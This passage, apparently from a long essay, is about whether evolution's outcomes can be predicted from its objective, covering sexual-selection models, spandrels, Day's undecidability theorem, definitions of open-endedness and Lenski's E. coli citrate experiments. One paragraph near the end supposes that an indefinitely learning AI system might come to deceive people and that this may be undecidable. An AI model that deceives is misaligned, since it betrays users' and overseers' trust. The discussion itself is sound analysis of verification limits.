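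According to *Sexual selection and the evolution of costly female preferences* (2000), even the smallest disadvantage to choosy females eventually removes both the preference and the exaggerated ornament in the standard models. The size of the disadvantage affects only how long this takes. Lande's line of equilibria therefore depends on choosing having no disadvantage at all, which is probably never exactly true. But without that assumption, the model no longer explains the peacock's long tail. Pomiankowski, Iwasa and Nee solved this problem by including mutation, which is more likely to spoil an elaborate ornament than to improve it. If mutation keeps shrinking tails, females who choose long ones continue to gain by having more attractive sons, and this gain can outweigh the disadvantage of choosing. The population still settles at a single equilibrium, but one with long tails and a preference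 for them.

Evolution is much more predictable when it has a single resting point, because populations with different histories converge on the same outcome. A forecaster could calculate that outcome from the fitness penalties, the mutation rates and the strength of selection. She couldn't calculate it from the objective alone, because the objective is the same whether or not choosing reduces fitness.

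However, costs don't guarantee a single outcome in finite populations. When Uyeda and colleagues added a small cost to their simulations, drift scattered the populations around the point. With a low enough cost and an effective population size of 1,000, the average ornaments of two populations could differ by nearly six times the standard deviation among males within a population. Some models with costs also have no resting point. *Biological Evolution and Statistical Physics* describes one by Iwasa and Pomiankowski in which a small cost makes the population alternate forever between fast runaway and slow decay, unless mutation is strong enough to stop the cycle. Of the 20 models in Mead and Arnold's review, five have a line of equilibria and another five can produce cycles.

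These models also take the ornament as given, so they don't explain why peacocks have long feathers with eyespots and nightingales have a song. *The evolution of mating preferences for genetic attractiveness and quality* (Henshaw, Fromhage and Jones, 2022) came closer to this question by letting up to 15 ornaments evolve in the same simulated population for a million generations. Some ornaments were purely arbitrary, while the size of others depended on the male's quality, meaning his ability to gather and use resources. Having a preference carried no penalty in itself, but a female who examined more males had fewer offspring.

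All the types evolved, but Henshaw and colleagues call the targets of preference "far from wholly random". Females more often came to prefer ornaments that reflected quality or stood out to their senses. When all the ornaments were arbitrary, females largely gave up searching once the penalty for doing so passed a low threshold, but when ornaments reflected quality, they kept searching at penalties a hundred times higher. Arbitrary ornaments could still survive at high penalties if other ornaments made searching worthwhile. A forecaster who knew a species' senses and way of life could therefore reasonably guess that its males would have conspicuous ornaments and that some of these would reflect their condition, but she would have much less basis for predicting eyespots.

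The same process can make one trait predictable and another unpredictable. In *Runaway evolution from male‐male competition*, Moore, McGlothlin and Wolf (2021) modelled males who judge a rival by a signal such as horn size. In their model, average aggression always settles at the benefit of winning divided by the harm from escalated fights, but signal size and body size have a line of equilibria like Lande's and can run away from it.

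### Side effects and new uses

Selection acts on whole organisms, so a trait that doesn't improve reproduction can still spread if it comes attached to one that does. Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin made this point in 1979 with an example from St Mark's Basilica in Venice. As *Low internal air space in plants with crassulacean acid metabolism may be an anatomical spandrel* (2023) retells it, the triangular spaces where the arches under the dome meet are an unavoidable result of setting a dome on arches, although they look as if they were left for the artwork that fills them. Gould and Lewontin called these spaces spandrels and argued that organisms are full of similar by-products. Biologists often cite the human chin, which has no obvious function and may be what remained as our ancestors' teeth and jaw muscles shrank.

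They criticised adaptationism, the habit of explaining every trait by a function that selection shaped it for. They accused its followers of splitting organisms into separate traits, inventing a story for each, and relying on "faith in the power of natural selection as an optimizing agent", in a passage that *More Thumbs Than Rules* quotes. The quarrel became so bitter that a speaker in the early 1980s announced he would say "banana" whenever he meant adaptation, according to an anecdote in *How much biology is in the product?*.

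A by-product of selection can be large and important. *Why did the human brain size evolve?* (2025) describes a model that reproduces the growth of the human brain although selection acts directly only on the number of mature ovarian follicles, the structures that release eggs. Brain size increases because the brain's development is linked to that of the follicles. In this model, larger brains are useful at first and become slightly harmful later. This is only a model, and it competes with other explanations of the human brain, but it illustrates how an observer could wrongly assume that selection had favoured large brains for their own sake.

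In 1982 Gould and Elisabeth Vrba coined the term exaptation for a trait that selection did not originally shape for its present use. Feathers are the usual example. Some dinosaurs that couldn't fly had them, probably for warmth or display, and feathers became part of a wing only later. An observer of those dinosaurs might have fully explained their feathers by their use at the time and had no reason to expect flight.

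Adaptationists' simplest answer is that selection continues to act on a trait after its use changes. A bird's flight feathers are stiff and have a narrow leading edge, which helps greatly in flight but does little to keep the bird warm. Exaptation may explain why birds fly with feathers while bats fly with skin, but adaptation to flight explains the shape of the feather. Every complex trait must have begun as something simpler, so an earlier use is not evidence against a later adaptation.

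Careful adaptationists had asked for strict evidence before Gould and Lewontin did. *The Elephant and the Spandrel* (2024) quotes the biologist George Williams, who had called adaptation "a special and onerous concept" to be used only when necessary. Gould and Lewontin's 1979 paper also doesn't establish how common by-products are. *Splendor and misery of adaptation* (2016) also questions functional stories but calls the 1979 argument "purely qualitative". Many traits are very hard to explain except as adaptations, and models that assume selection has found a good solution have sometimes predicted what biologists later observed.

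Spandrels are also a weaker argument for unpredictability than they seem. An architect who knows that a dome will rest on arches can predict the spaces between them. Similarly, a biologist who understood how jaws develop might have predicted the chin. By-products can't be predicted from what selection favours alone, but they may be easy to predict for someone who also knows how the organism grows. Exaptation is harder to foresee, because a forecaster would have to think of uses that a trait doesn't yet have, in conditions that the organism hasn't yet met.

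### Chance, history and ignorance

These models include both chance and dependence on the starting point, the two ideas that Beatty found in Gould's concept of contingency. A forecast can also fail because the forecaster overlooked an existing constraint.

The outcome for the population that starts at *ab* depends on chance. Someone who knows all four fitness values can calculate the odds of two to one, but if the order in which mutations arise and survive really is random, learning more about the starting population won't improve her prediction. Drift along Lande's line is similar.

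Without drift, the outcome in Lande's model depends only on history. Suppose the earlier values still apply, the preference rises by 0.5 for each unit added to the tail, and two populations start with tails of 10. If females initially prefer tails of 13 in one population and 16 in the other, the tails will end at 15 and 20 respectively. The populations will differ permanently, but anyone who knew how they started could have predicted both results exactly.

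Not knowing about a constraint can make a forecaster wrongly confident as well as uncertain. If she had measured *ab*, *Ab* and *aB* but not *AB*, she might add the two advantages and expect *AB* to have a fitness of 1.15. She would then predict that every population would end there, and she would be wrong every time, for reasons unrelated to chance.

Tazzyman and colleagues found a real example of a missing constraint. In Lande's model and most of its successors, sexual selection should make ornaments smaller than the best size for survival as often as it makes them larger. But when Tazzyman and colleagues surveyed 148 articles on mate choice, they found 40 species in which females judged males by a body part such as a tail or fin, and in 34 of these the females clearly preferred an exaggerated version. They tested three explanations in their model and concluded that larger ornaments are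 probably easier to notice and compare. Once they included this advantage, ornaments could run away towards larger sizes but not towards smaller ones.

The researchers already knew the pattern when they looked for its cause, and biologists may also be more likely to miss small ornaments. Even so, a direction that had seemed arbitrary was probably due to how animals perceive things. Someone who sees only that two related species have different tails can't tell whether chance, history or an unnoticed constraint caused the difference. Distinguishing these causes would require running evolution repeatedly from the same starting point and then from different ones.

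## Mathematical limits on predicting open-ended processes

The models of peaks and ornaments began with a complete list of possible outcomes, such as four genotypes or a range of tail lengths. Real evolution keeps producing genotypes that were not listed in advance. Day (2011), in *Computability, Gödel's Incompleteness Theorem, and an Inherent Limit*, asked whether this limits prediction even for someone with a perfect model of how a population changes from one generation to the next. He proved that such a person can answer every question about which populations will ever occur only if evolution is "progressive" in a special mathematical sense.

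### Questions that no procedure can settle

A yes-or-no question about whole numbers, such as "is this number prime?", is decidable if a single mechanical procedure can take any whole number and give the right answer after a finite, though possibly very large, number of steps.

Alan Turing showed in 1936 that some questions are undecidable. His example, now called the halting problem, is whether a given computer program will eventually stop or run forever. If a checker could always answer this correctly, a programmer could write a program that runs the checker on the program's own code and then does the opposite, looping forever if the answer is "stops" and stopping if the answer is "runs forever". The checker would be wrong about this program, so no such checker can exist. Running a program can't always settle the question, because one that hasn't stopped after a billion steps might stop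 on the next step or never. Programmers can still prove that many particular programs stop, but no single method works for all programs.

Computational irreducibility is a different obstacle. A process is irreducible if nobody can find its state at a distant step much faster than by running every earlier step. A question about the millionth step is still decidable, but answering it takes about as much work as running the process to that step.

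### Evolution as a map between whole numbers

Day imagines a well-mixed population with a maximum size. Each member carries one piece of DNA, which can mutate in content and in length without limit, and the members survive and reproduce in a way that depends only on the population's current genetic make-up. DNA is a string of four letters, so a computer can number all the possible strings and, from these, all the possible populations. If E(n) is the number of the population in generation n, evolution becomes

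E(n+1) = G(E(n))

where G is the rule that turns each population into the next one.

Day assumes that the predictor can compute G exactly. This requires knowing far more than the objective, including how every genotype affects survival in every possible population, and which mutations will arise and when. Every predictor in the earlier grid about flight had less information.

Day calls evolution open-ended if it never returns to an earlier population. A return would start a loop, because G always gives a population the same successor, and the predictor could then list every outcome by watching the loop once. Without loops, the predictor has to work out whether an arbitrary population *x* will ever occur. Day's example is whether the 1918 influenza strain will cause another pandemic.

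According to Day's theorem, this question is decidable for every *x* if and only if there is a one-to-one scheme, which a computer could follow, for renumbering the populations so that the number rises in every generation. Day calls evolution progressive when such a scheme exists. The number need not correspond to size, complexity or anything else a biologist would measure.

### The two halves of the proof

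It is easy to see why a rising number makes the question decidable. Take the invented rule

E(n+1) = E(n) + the sum of the digits of E(n)

and start at 1. The population passes through 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 23, 28, 38, 49, 62, 70, 77, 91 and 101. To find out whether population 50 ever occurs, the predictor runs the rule until it reaches or passes 50. It goes from 49 to 62, and every later number is higher still, so population 50 never occurs. Whole numbers that always rise must eventually pass any target, so her wait will end, and she needs no formula for the sequence.

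The other half of the proof starts from a decidable question and constructs a rising code. For example, suppose a rule subtracts 1 from any number that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, and adds 4 to any number that leaves a remainder of 1. Starting at 2, it gives 2, 1, 5, 4, 8, 7, 11, 10 and so on. The numbers go up and down, but whether a given number ever occurs is decidable, because the sequence reaches every number except the multiples of 3. Day's recipe goes through the old numbers in order and assigns each population a new one. A population that never occurs gets the next unused odd number, and a population that does occur gets twice the number of its generation.

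| Old number | When it occurs | New number |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Generation 2 | 4 |
| 2 | Generation 1 | 2 |
| 3 | Never | 1 |
| 4 | Generation 4 | 8 |
| 5 | Generation 3 | 6 |
| 6 | Never | 3 |

Under the new numbering, the same history runs 2, 4, 6, 8 and so on. This method works for any decidable case, because the predictor can always find out whether one population occurs before moving on to the next. So if no rising code exists, no procedure can determine for every population whether it occurs.

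A forecaster can't use the recipe, because constructing the code requires already knowing all the answers. Day accepts that his theorem will probably not show whether real evolution is progressive, and suggests that some readers may prefer to treat the theorem as a definition of progress.

Day also proves that some of these questions are undecidable, without which the theorem would be of little interest. A list of computer programs that stop illustrates the idea. We can produce the list by numbering all possible programs, running them in turns for a few more steps each round, and writing down each program's number as soon as it stops. If we treat this list as the history of a population, the predictor can always work out the next number by finding the current one on the list and waiting for another program to stop. The history never repeats, and it never ends, because infinitely many programs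 stop. But population 5,000 occurs only if program 5,000 stops, and no procedure can determine for every program whether it stops. The predictor can confirm that a population occurs by waiting for it, but she can't always rule out one that doesn't.

### Quantities that never fall

Biologists have found quantities that never decrease during evolution, at least in some models. One is free fitness, a measure related to entropy that Yoh Iwasa described in 1988. Day points out that many different populations, perhaps infinitely many, have the same free fitness, so it does not provide the rising code. A population could go on changing indefinitely while its free fitness stayed the same. Iwasa's model also had a finite number of states and settled to an equilibrium, so it was not open-ended.

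Different populations can share a value of the quantity without preventing prediction, provided the quantity keeps rising by a minimum amount. If the longest genome in a population grew by at least one letter every generation, the predictor could wait until that genome was longer than any in the target population, even though countless populations have genomes of the same length. Free fitness can stall, so the predictor can't use it this way. Similarly, the second law of thermodynamics fails as a rising code because the entropy of the living part need not increase, even though that of the whole physical system does.

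### Predictions that remain possible

Day stresses that his theorem doesn't make a predictive theory of evolution impossible. Any question about a fixed number of generations is decidable, because anyone who knew G could apply it once for each generation. For example, they could find out whether a strain will return within 10,000 generations by applying G 10,000 times.

Biologists also confidently predict that microbes will evolve resistance to a drug. Day gives two reasons why this is compatible with his theorem. First, the prediction is inductive, based on having seen resistance evolve many times, whereas the theorem restricts only what someone can deduce from a model of the mechanism. Second, evolution under pressure from a drug may be progressive locally, with some quantity that rises as resistance spreads. Even if it isn't, a theory might still answer every question about resistance,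 because the theorem rules out only a theory that answers every question about everything.

This last point weakens Day's influenza example. He writes that whether the 1918 strain will return is unanswerable unless influenza evolution is progressive, but his theorem doesn't establish that for any single question. Someone might find a reason why that strain can't return, just as a programmer can prove that a particular program never stops.

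Predicting traits instead of genotypes doesn't necessarily help. A trait corresponds to a set of genotypes, so the predictor still has to know whether evolution will ever produce a genotype in that set. Day allows an exception if the possible traits vary in only a limited number of ways and are enough alone to predict the next generation, but he thinks this is unlikely to hold for every trait.

Day also extends the theorem to evolution with chance events, by asking which populations ever have a nonzero probability of occurring. Biologists would usually want to ignore outcomes with a negligible probability. Day conjectures, but does not prove, that a similar theorem holds for outcomes whose probability is above some small threshold.

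### The objection that real populations are finite

Living things have a limited supply of atoms, so the number of possible populations is finite. A deterministic process with finitely many states must eventually repeat itself, so every question about which states occur is decidable. *Prestatability in the Macroscopic Limit* (Palessandro, 2026) proves a similar result for finite systems in general but adds that the search may be hopeless in practice. A network of only 100 on-off switches has about 10³⁰ states, and a computer checking a billion per second would need about 40 trillion years to check them all. The smallest segment of the influenza genome, with about 800 letters, has 4⁸⁰⁰ possible versions.

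Day answers the objection by adopting a stricter standard for decidability. He calls a system effectively infinite when it has too many states for an exhaustive search to be reasonable, and he counts a question as decidable only if the number of steps needed to answer it has a limit that doesn't depend on the number of states. He then sketches a proof that the link with progressive evolution still holds. He also argues that a theory of evolution shouldn't depend on the size of one particular world, just as arithmetic doesn't stop at the largest number anyone will need.

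This answer is reasonable, but it changes the conclusion. A procedure exists for finite systems but not for infinite ones, and the computation it requires may grow with the size of the system. People solve many problems of that kind every day. Whether the computation is prohibitive depends on the particular question and can't be determined from the theorem.

### Listing the possibilities in advance

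Day's predictor can at least number every possible population before evolution starts. *No entailing laws, but enablement in the evolution of the biosphere* (Longo, Montévil and Kauffman, 2012) denies that anyone can do the same for the traits and functions that matter to selection. It argues that a physicist first specifies a phase space, the set of all states a system could be in, and then writes equations for how the system moves through it.

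1. A part of an organism has an indefinite number of possible uses, and these have no natural order, so no algorithm can list them.
2. Selection reveals which uses matter only after organisms have survived by them.
3. Nobody can therefore specify in advance the variables that a law of evolution would have to describe, or the niches in which selection will act.
4. Without these, nobody can write or solve equations of motion for the biosphere, so no law entails its evolution.

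Longo and colleagues prefer to say that a new niche "enables" further evolution rather than causing it. The feathers of flightless dinosaurs, for example, made flight possible but didn't cause it. Their argument still allows ordinary physical explanations of existing organs, such as the heart. They also acknowledge the "stunning similarity" between the eyes of octopuses and vertebrates, which evolved independently. This similarity counts against reading their argument to mean that nobody could anticipate a future trait, because an observer who had seen one such eye could have described the other in broad terms.

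The first step is also open to doubt. A computer could list every possible English sentence, starting with the shortest, and the list would include every use of a feather that anyone will ever describe in one. The list would be useless because nobody could tell which sentences would turn out to matter, which is a harder problem than listing them.

Palessandro makes this distinction precise. He imagines an endless row of hidden switches and one visible switch, which copies the setting of a different hidden switch at each step. Predicting the visible switch requires knowing the hidden ones it will copy, so the relevant variables keep changing, although the full list of candidates is available from the start. If the visible switch copies the hidden ones in order, a predictor can say exactly when each will matter. If a general-purpose computation determines the choice, determining whether a given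 switch will ever matter is equivalent to the halting problem. Endless novelty is therefore not enough to make a process undecidable, because both systems bring in new variables forever but only the second is unpredictable.

### Other definitions of open-endedness

Day treats any process that never repeats as open-ended, even one that only counts upwards. To exclude such trivial cases, Hernández-Orozco, Hernández-Quiroz and Zenil (2016), in *Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open Ended Evolution and Emergence*, require complexity to keep growing without large drops, which they call strong open-ended evolution. Their measures of complexity give low values to a million zeros and to a million coin tosses, because neither has much structure. They consider an organism or population adapted if a short program could reconstruct its environment from its state.

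A mathematical proof shows that if a process keeps returning to adapted states and shows strong open-ended evolution, no algorithm can compute when all those states will occur. Any algorithm can identify only a finite number of them. The resulting behaviour is called irreducible because no computable rule leads from the initial conditions to the whole series of adapted behaviours.

This links unpredictability to growing complexity more directly than Day's theorem does, but it applies only to processes that meet the definition. Nobody has shown that life does, and a biosphere that suffered ever larger losses of complexity would not. The proof also assumes infinitely many possible states. Hernández-Orozco and colleagues give an example adapted from a model by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, but calculating its next state requires a solution to the halting problem. Day's predictor could not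 run it, so the example doesn't show that a process with computable steps can be open-ended in the strong sense.

In López-Díaz, Rivera Torres and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks*, the approach is experimental. A Boolean network is a set of on-off switches, each of which responds to some of the others, and biologists use such networks as simple models of gene regulation. López-Díaz and colleagues simulated networks of 100 switches for a million steps, with 1,000 networks at each level of connectivity. Their score rises when a network enters several long-lasting cycles one after another:

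Ω = (1/T²) × the sum of (cycle length × time spent) over all cycles found in T steps

An ordinary deterministic network soon settles into one cycle. If that cycle has 50 states, the score after a million steps is about 0.00005 and keeps falling. Pure noise also scores close to zero, because it never stays anywhere. When all the switches changed together, networks that occasionally swapped one set of rules for another scored highest at low to medium connectivity. The same networks scored almost zero when the wiring was uneven and the switches changed at random times.

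López-Díaz and colleagues call the added mechanisms "undecidability-adjacent", but the experiments don't demonstrate undecidability. The networks have a finite number of states, so the score must approach zero in the long run, and much of the novelty comes from random choices. The simulations are better evidence for a different claim, that sustained novelty depends on how a system's rules, wiring and timing fit together.

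Researchers at Google DeepMind define open-endedness by what an observer can predict. In Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, L(t, T) is the average error of an observer who has watched a system until time t and tries to predict what it will produce at a later time T. The system is open-ended for her if it meets two conditions:

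- Novelty: for every t and T, there is some later time T′ for which L(t, T′) > L(t, T).
- Learnability: if she watches until a later time t′, still before T, then L(t′, T) < L(t, T).

Her predictions from what she already knows therefore get worse the further ahead she looks, while further observation always improves them. A television showing random noise fails the test, because she soon learns all there is to know about the noise. A television that keeps switching to unrelated channels also fails, because watching the old channels doesn't help her predict the next one. A machine that designs aircraft could be open-ended for an engineering student but not for a mouse, which can't learn from the designs, or for an alien expert who finds nothing new in them.

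Hughes and colleagues give AlphaGo as an example of an open-ended system. It learned the board game Go partly by playing against itself, with the objective of winning. It made some moves that professionals would rarely have chosen. People improved by studying these moves, but the program kept finding strategies that beat human players. Knowing its objective and training method gave some reason to expect strong play, but much less reason to expect those particular moves. The case also shows that an open-ended system can become more predictable to people who study its earlier products.

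### From undecidable questions to practical ones

Day notes that his theorem applies to any process that moves through whole numbers without repeating. The theorem doesn't use natural selection, so it can't show whether knowing an objective helps with prediction. It does show that even someone who knows the mechanism completely may be unable to answer every question about an unlimited future. This is a much narrower claim than the claim that the products of selection or training are unpredictable.

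The theorem matters most for guarantees that something will never happen. If a developer lets an AI system learn and change indefinitely, the question of whether it will ever deceive anyone may be undecidable. The developer could still ask for a guarantee over a fixed period, or restrict the system to changes whose effects she could prove.

Most forecasts have a deadline and need only be probably right. A training run also ends after a finite number of steps, so developers can find out what it produces by running it. But they would like to know beforehand, and they can't test the finished model in every situation. Irreducibility, the lack of any shortcut to running a process, is closer to this difficulty than undecidability is, but it too depends on how detailed the prediction must be. Suppose a small population grows at each step by the sum of the digits of its current size. The obvious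 way to find out whether it ever lands on exactly 1,000,000 is to run the rule, but it must eventually pass a million because it grows by at least one at every step.

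## Experiments that run evolution more than once

The model of two interacting mutations showed that identical populations can evolve differently, but not how often real ones do. Biologists can find out by starting many populations from the same organism, keeping them in the same conditions and comparing the results. They can also start from different organisms to see how much the starting point matters. Bacteria suit this work because they breed quickly and survive freezing, so a biologist can revive an ancestor and let it evolve again. Programmers run similar experiments on evolving computer programs, where they can specify the objective exactly.

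### Twelve populations from one ancestor

In February 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski founded twelve populations of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* from a single ancestor. They were genetically identical except for a harmless marker that distinguished six from the other six. Each population lives in its own flask, in a liquid whose main food is a small amount of glucose. Every day researchers move 1 per cent of each population into fresh liquid, where the bacteria multiply a hundredfold, which takes about 6.6 generations. The strain can't exchange genes, so all new variation comes from mutation. The researchers freeze a sample of each population every 500 generations, and by August 2024 the populations had passed 80,000 generations.

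The twelve populations adapted in much the same way. Blount (2011), in *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population*, reports that fitness rose quickly in all of them and then more slowly. By generation 20,000 the bacteria grew about 70 per cent faster than their ancestor. The cells became larger and began growing sooner after each transfer, and every population lost the ability to feed on the sugar ribose. At least three genes acquired mutations in all twelve populations, although most genes acquired none in any.

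Fitness increased regularly enough to be forecast. In 2013 Michael Wiser and colleagues found that fitness over the first 50,000 generations followed a power law, a curve on which improvement keeps slowing but never stops. Two years later, measurements up to generation 60,000 matched the predictions of a curve fitted to earlier data. The forecast relied on decades of data from the same populations, so it doesn't show that anyone could have predicted the curve when the experiment began in 1988.

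The populations differ in their details. Even when the same gene mutated in several of them, the exact mutation was almost always different. Half of the populations evolved faults in DNA repair, which greatly increased their mutation rates. In one population, two types of cell have lived together since before generation 6,000. One type grows faster on glucose, and the other survives better after the glucose runs out, partly by feeding on the remains of dead cells of the first type. Lenski knew the objective and the ancestor, and he had designed the environment, keeping the glucose low partly to make such relationships less likely, but one still evolved.

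### One population that feeds on citrate

The liquid in the flasks also contains about twelve molecules of citrate for every molecule of glucose. Bernard Davis, the microbiologist who developed the recipe in the 1940s, included citrate because he had found that it helped penicillin kill bacteria in his experiments. *E. coli* normally can't feed on citrate when oxygen is present, because it doesn't switch on the gene for the protein that would carry citrate into the cell. Microbiologists treat this inability as a defining trait of the species.

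In January 2003 one of the flasks looked much cloudier than the others. Contamination had caused every earlier case, so the laboratory discarded the population and restarted it from the sample frozen at generation 33,000. Within three weeks the flask was cloudy again. Tests showed that the bacteria were descended from Lenski's original strain and were feeding on citrate. The researchers then searched the frozen samples and found the first citrate users at generation 31,500, when they made up about 0.5 per cent of the population. Later mutations improved the trait, and the population then grew several times larger.

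The trait might have needed an extremely rare mutation that could have happened at any time, or earlier mutations in this population might have made it easier to evolve. Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008) tested these explanations in *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation* by reviving frozen bacteria from different generations and letting them evolve again. Bacteria from all generations should evolve the trait equally often if it depended only on a rare mutation, whereas those from later generations should evolve it more often if it depended on earlier mutations.

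They ran three experiments. The first repeated the original conditions for about 3,700 generations. In the other two, they spread large numbers of cells on plates where citrate was the only food and waited 59 days in one and 45 in the other. The table shows how many cultures produced citrate users.

| Generation of the revived bacteria | Original conditions | Plates, 59 days | Plates, 45 days |
|---|---|---|---|
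| Ancestor to 15,000 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 40 | 0 of 800 |
| 20,000 to 30,000 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 150 | 4 of 1,200 |
| 30,500 to 32,500 | 4 of 30 | 5 of 150 | 4 of 800 |

To check whether luck could explain the pattern, Blount and colleagues shuffled the results among the starting generations a million times for each experiment. The probability of successes at least as late as the observed ones was 0.0085 in the first experiment, 0.0007 in the second and 0.08 in the third. The third result is weak alone, mainly because bacteria from generation 20,000 succeeded twice, but the combined probability for all three experiments is below 1 in 10,000.

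They also estimated how often the trait arises by mutation. None of 8.4 trillion ancestral cells produced it. If the expected number of mutants had been three, the probability of seeing none would have been

e⁻³ ≈ 0.05

so the ancestral rate is probably no higher than 3 divided by 8.4 trillion, or about 3.6 mutations per ten trillion cells in each generation. For later bacteria that had already shown they could evolve the trait, the estimate was 6.6 per ten trillion. Blount and colleagues concluded that earlier mutations had at least doubled the rate, and probably increased it by much more. However, the second estimate rests on only two mutants in 280 cultures, so it is very imprecise.

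The replays therefore support both ideas that Beatty found in Gould's work. The outcome depended on history, because the population's earlier mutations affected its chances. It also depended on luck, because even with bacteria from generation 30,500 or later, 967 of 980 cultures produced no citrate users.

Later work explained much of this history. The decisive mutation made a second copy of the citrate transporter gene and placed it next to a genetic switch that is on when oxygen is present. The first citrate users grew very poorly on it, and further copies of the gene improved their growth. Turner, Blount and colleagues (2023), in *Evolution of a cross-feeding interaction following a key innovation*, trace the opportunity for this change to an earlier adaptation to acetate, a waste product that some cells release and others eat. That adaptation seems to have changed the bacteria's metabolism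 so that taking in citrate, previously harmful, became slightly useful.

Timing also mattered. Highly beneficial mutations were common early in the experiment and became rarer as the populations adapted. A cell with one of these early mutations could easily have displaced a weak citrate user. Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, conclude that citrate use depended on a population keeping its potential to evolve the trait until this competition subsided. A forecaster in 1988 might have noticed the unused citrate, and Lenski's laboratory did think that citrate users might evolve. But the forecaster would have been much less likely to guess that the trait would appear in a single flask after some 31,000 generations and would depend on acetate.

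### Faster evolution under direct selection

In 2016 Dustin Van Hofwegen and colleagues reported 46 independent citrate-using mutants that had evolved in only 12 to 100 generations. They had left starving bacteria with citrate for long periods, so any cell that could use it had a large advantage. The mutations were of the same kinds as those in Lenski's population. The team concluded that the trait had been rare in Lenski's flasks because of how he ran the experiment.

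John Roth and Sophie Maisnier-Patin suggested that the conditions made such a difference because citrate use in Lenski's experiment was an advantage for less than a day at a time, after the glucose ran out. Each transfer then supplied fresh glucose, which again favoured the cells that were best at using it. Van Hofwegen's bacteria, by contrast, had seven days of uninterrupted selection for citrate use. Lenski replied that he objected to the interpretation, not the data. His own team had obtained several citrate-using mutants within weeks during the replays, and he maintained that the trait had still depended on earlier mutations in the original population.

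The two sets of results are compatible. How easily citrate use evolves depends on how strongly the conditions select for it, and Van Hofwegen's conditions selected for it much more strongly than Lenski's did. Someone might have predicted this difference from the feeding schedules, but not from the fact alone that both experiments favoured the better reproducers.

The choice of strain probably mattered too. The protein that brings citrate into the cell expels a smaller molecule, such as succinate, in exchange, and the cell must recover this molecule to benefit fully. *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype* reports that the common laboratory strain K12 makes the transporter that recovers succinate whenever succinate is present, but Lenski's strain B needs a mutation to do so. If Lenski had started with K12, his bacteria would have needed one fewer mutation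 to grow well on citrate.

Leiby, Harcombe and Marx (2012), in *Multiple long-term, experimentally-evolved populations of Escherichia coli acquire dependence upon citrate*, showed that three other populations had evolved to need citrate to grow best on glucose. They use the citrate to obtain iron, not as food. Blount, Maddamsetti and colleagues (2020), in *Genomic and phenotypic evolution of Escherichia coli*, let bacteria that can eat citrate evolve for another 2,500 generations, some with citrate as their only food. Separate populations acquired many similar mutations, but some seemed to become less fit, which surprised the researchers.

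Replays can also show that an outcome was a fluke. For thousands of generations, a minority of cells that couldn't eat citrate survived alongside the citrate users, then died out between generations 43,500 and 44,000. Caroline Turner and colleagues restarted the population twenty times from a sample frozen 500 generations before the extinction, and the minority survived every time. The researchers concluded that some rare disturbance in the flask had wiped it out in the original population. With only the original record, a biologist could easily have come up with a convincing but wrong explanation for why the citrate users were bound to win.

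### Separating adaptation, chance and history

The citrate experiments measured how history affects one trait that either evolves or doesn't. In 1995 Michael Travisano and colleagues devised a way to compare the effects of adaptation, chance and history on traits that vary by degree. They took a bacterium from each of Lenski's twelve populations after 2,000 generations, founded three new populations from each one, and grew all 36 for 1,000 generations on a different sugar, maltose. They then made three comparisons:

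- Adaptation is the change in the average of all the populations.
- Chance is the difference that arises between populations with the same founder.
- History is the difference that remains between groups with different founders.

The founders had adapted to glucose, and they differed much more in how well they grew on maltose. By the end of the experiment, most of that difference in fitness had gone. Cell size, which was only weakly related to fitness, still depended much more on history and chance than fitness did. It makes sense that a trait close to the objective is easier to predict, since selection pushes it in the same direction in every population, while a trait that barely affects the objective can still reflect a population's history.

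Evolutionary history sometimes affects a population's traits as well as its genes, so experimenters can't assume that traits will evolve the same way from different starting points. *Genotypic but not phenotypic historical contingency revealed by viral experimental evolution* found that history affected a virus's genes but not its traits. But *Phenotypic and Genotypic Adaptation of Escherichia coli to Thermal Stress* found that when bacteria adapted to a stressful temperature, both their traits and their genes depended on the genotype they started with.

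### The same genes but different mutations

In 2012 Olivier Tenaillon and colleagues reported a much larger experiment on repeatability. They grew 115 populations of *E. coli* from one ancestor for 2,000 generations at 42.2°C, a stressful temperature for the species, and sequenced one bacterium from each population. They found 1,331 mutations at more than 600 places in the genome.

Any two populations shared few exact mutations, but they overlapped much more in which genes had mutated, and in which operons, the groups of neighbouring genes that a cell switches on together. Many populations followed one of two main routes, altering either the enzyme that copies DNA into RNA or a protein that determines where that enzyme stops. After seeing a hundred of these populations, a forecaster would have had a good chance of predicting which parts of the cell would change in the next one, but little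 chance of predicting the exact mutations.

Daniel Weinreich and colleagues examined the order of mutations in 2006. They studied five mutations in a bacterial enzyme that together increase resistance to the antibiotic cefotaxime about 100,000 times. There are

5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120

possible orders in which the enzyme could acquire them, one at a time. The researchers built every combination of the five mutations and measured how much resistance it gave. In only 18 of the 120 orders did every step increase resistance, and many of those 18 were very unlikely. In the other 102, at least one step gave no benefit or was harmful, so selection wouldn't have favoured it.

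Interactions between mutations can therefore make evolution either more or less predictable. In the earlier example of two clashing mutations, the interaction created a second peak where a population could get stuck. In the enzyme, interactions closed off most routes to a single peak. Weinreich and colleagues worked this out from measurements without watching the enzyme evolve, so anyone with those measurements could have predicted which routes were likely. But the researchers already knew which five mutations to study. A forecaster starting with the original enzyme would have had to find them among thousands of possible changes.

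The same kind of dependence can make separate populations evolve alike. *Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion is characterized by extreme parallelism* reports that separate populations of starving bacteria evolved in extremely similar ways, although it was common for mutations to be beneficial only after certain others had occurred. The paper calls this "contingency". If almost every population acquires the first mutation, almost every population can then benefit from the second, so contingency in this sense doesn't imply that a replay would turn out differently.

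### Evolution in computers

Biologists have to infer what selection favours from which organisms reproduce, but in computer experiments the programmer chooses what to reward. Nobody can then explain a failed prediction by saying they misunderstood what the process rewarded. In Avida, short programs copy themselves inside a virtual computer. Copying errors act as mutations, and programs that perform certain logical operations receive more computing time, so they copy themselves faster.

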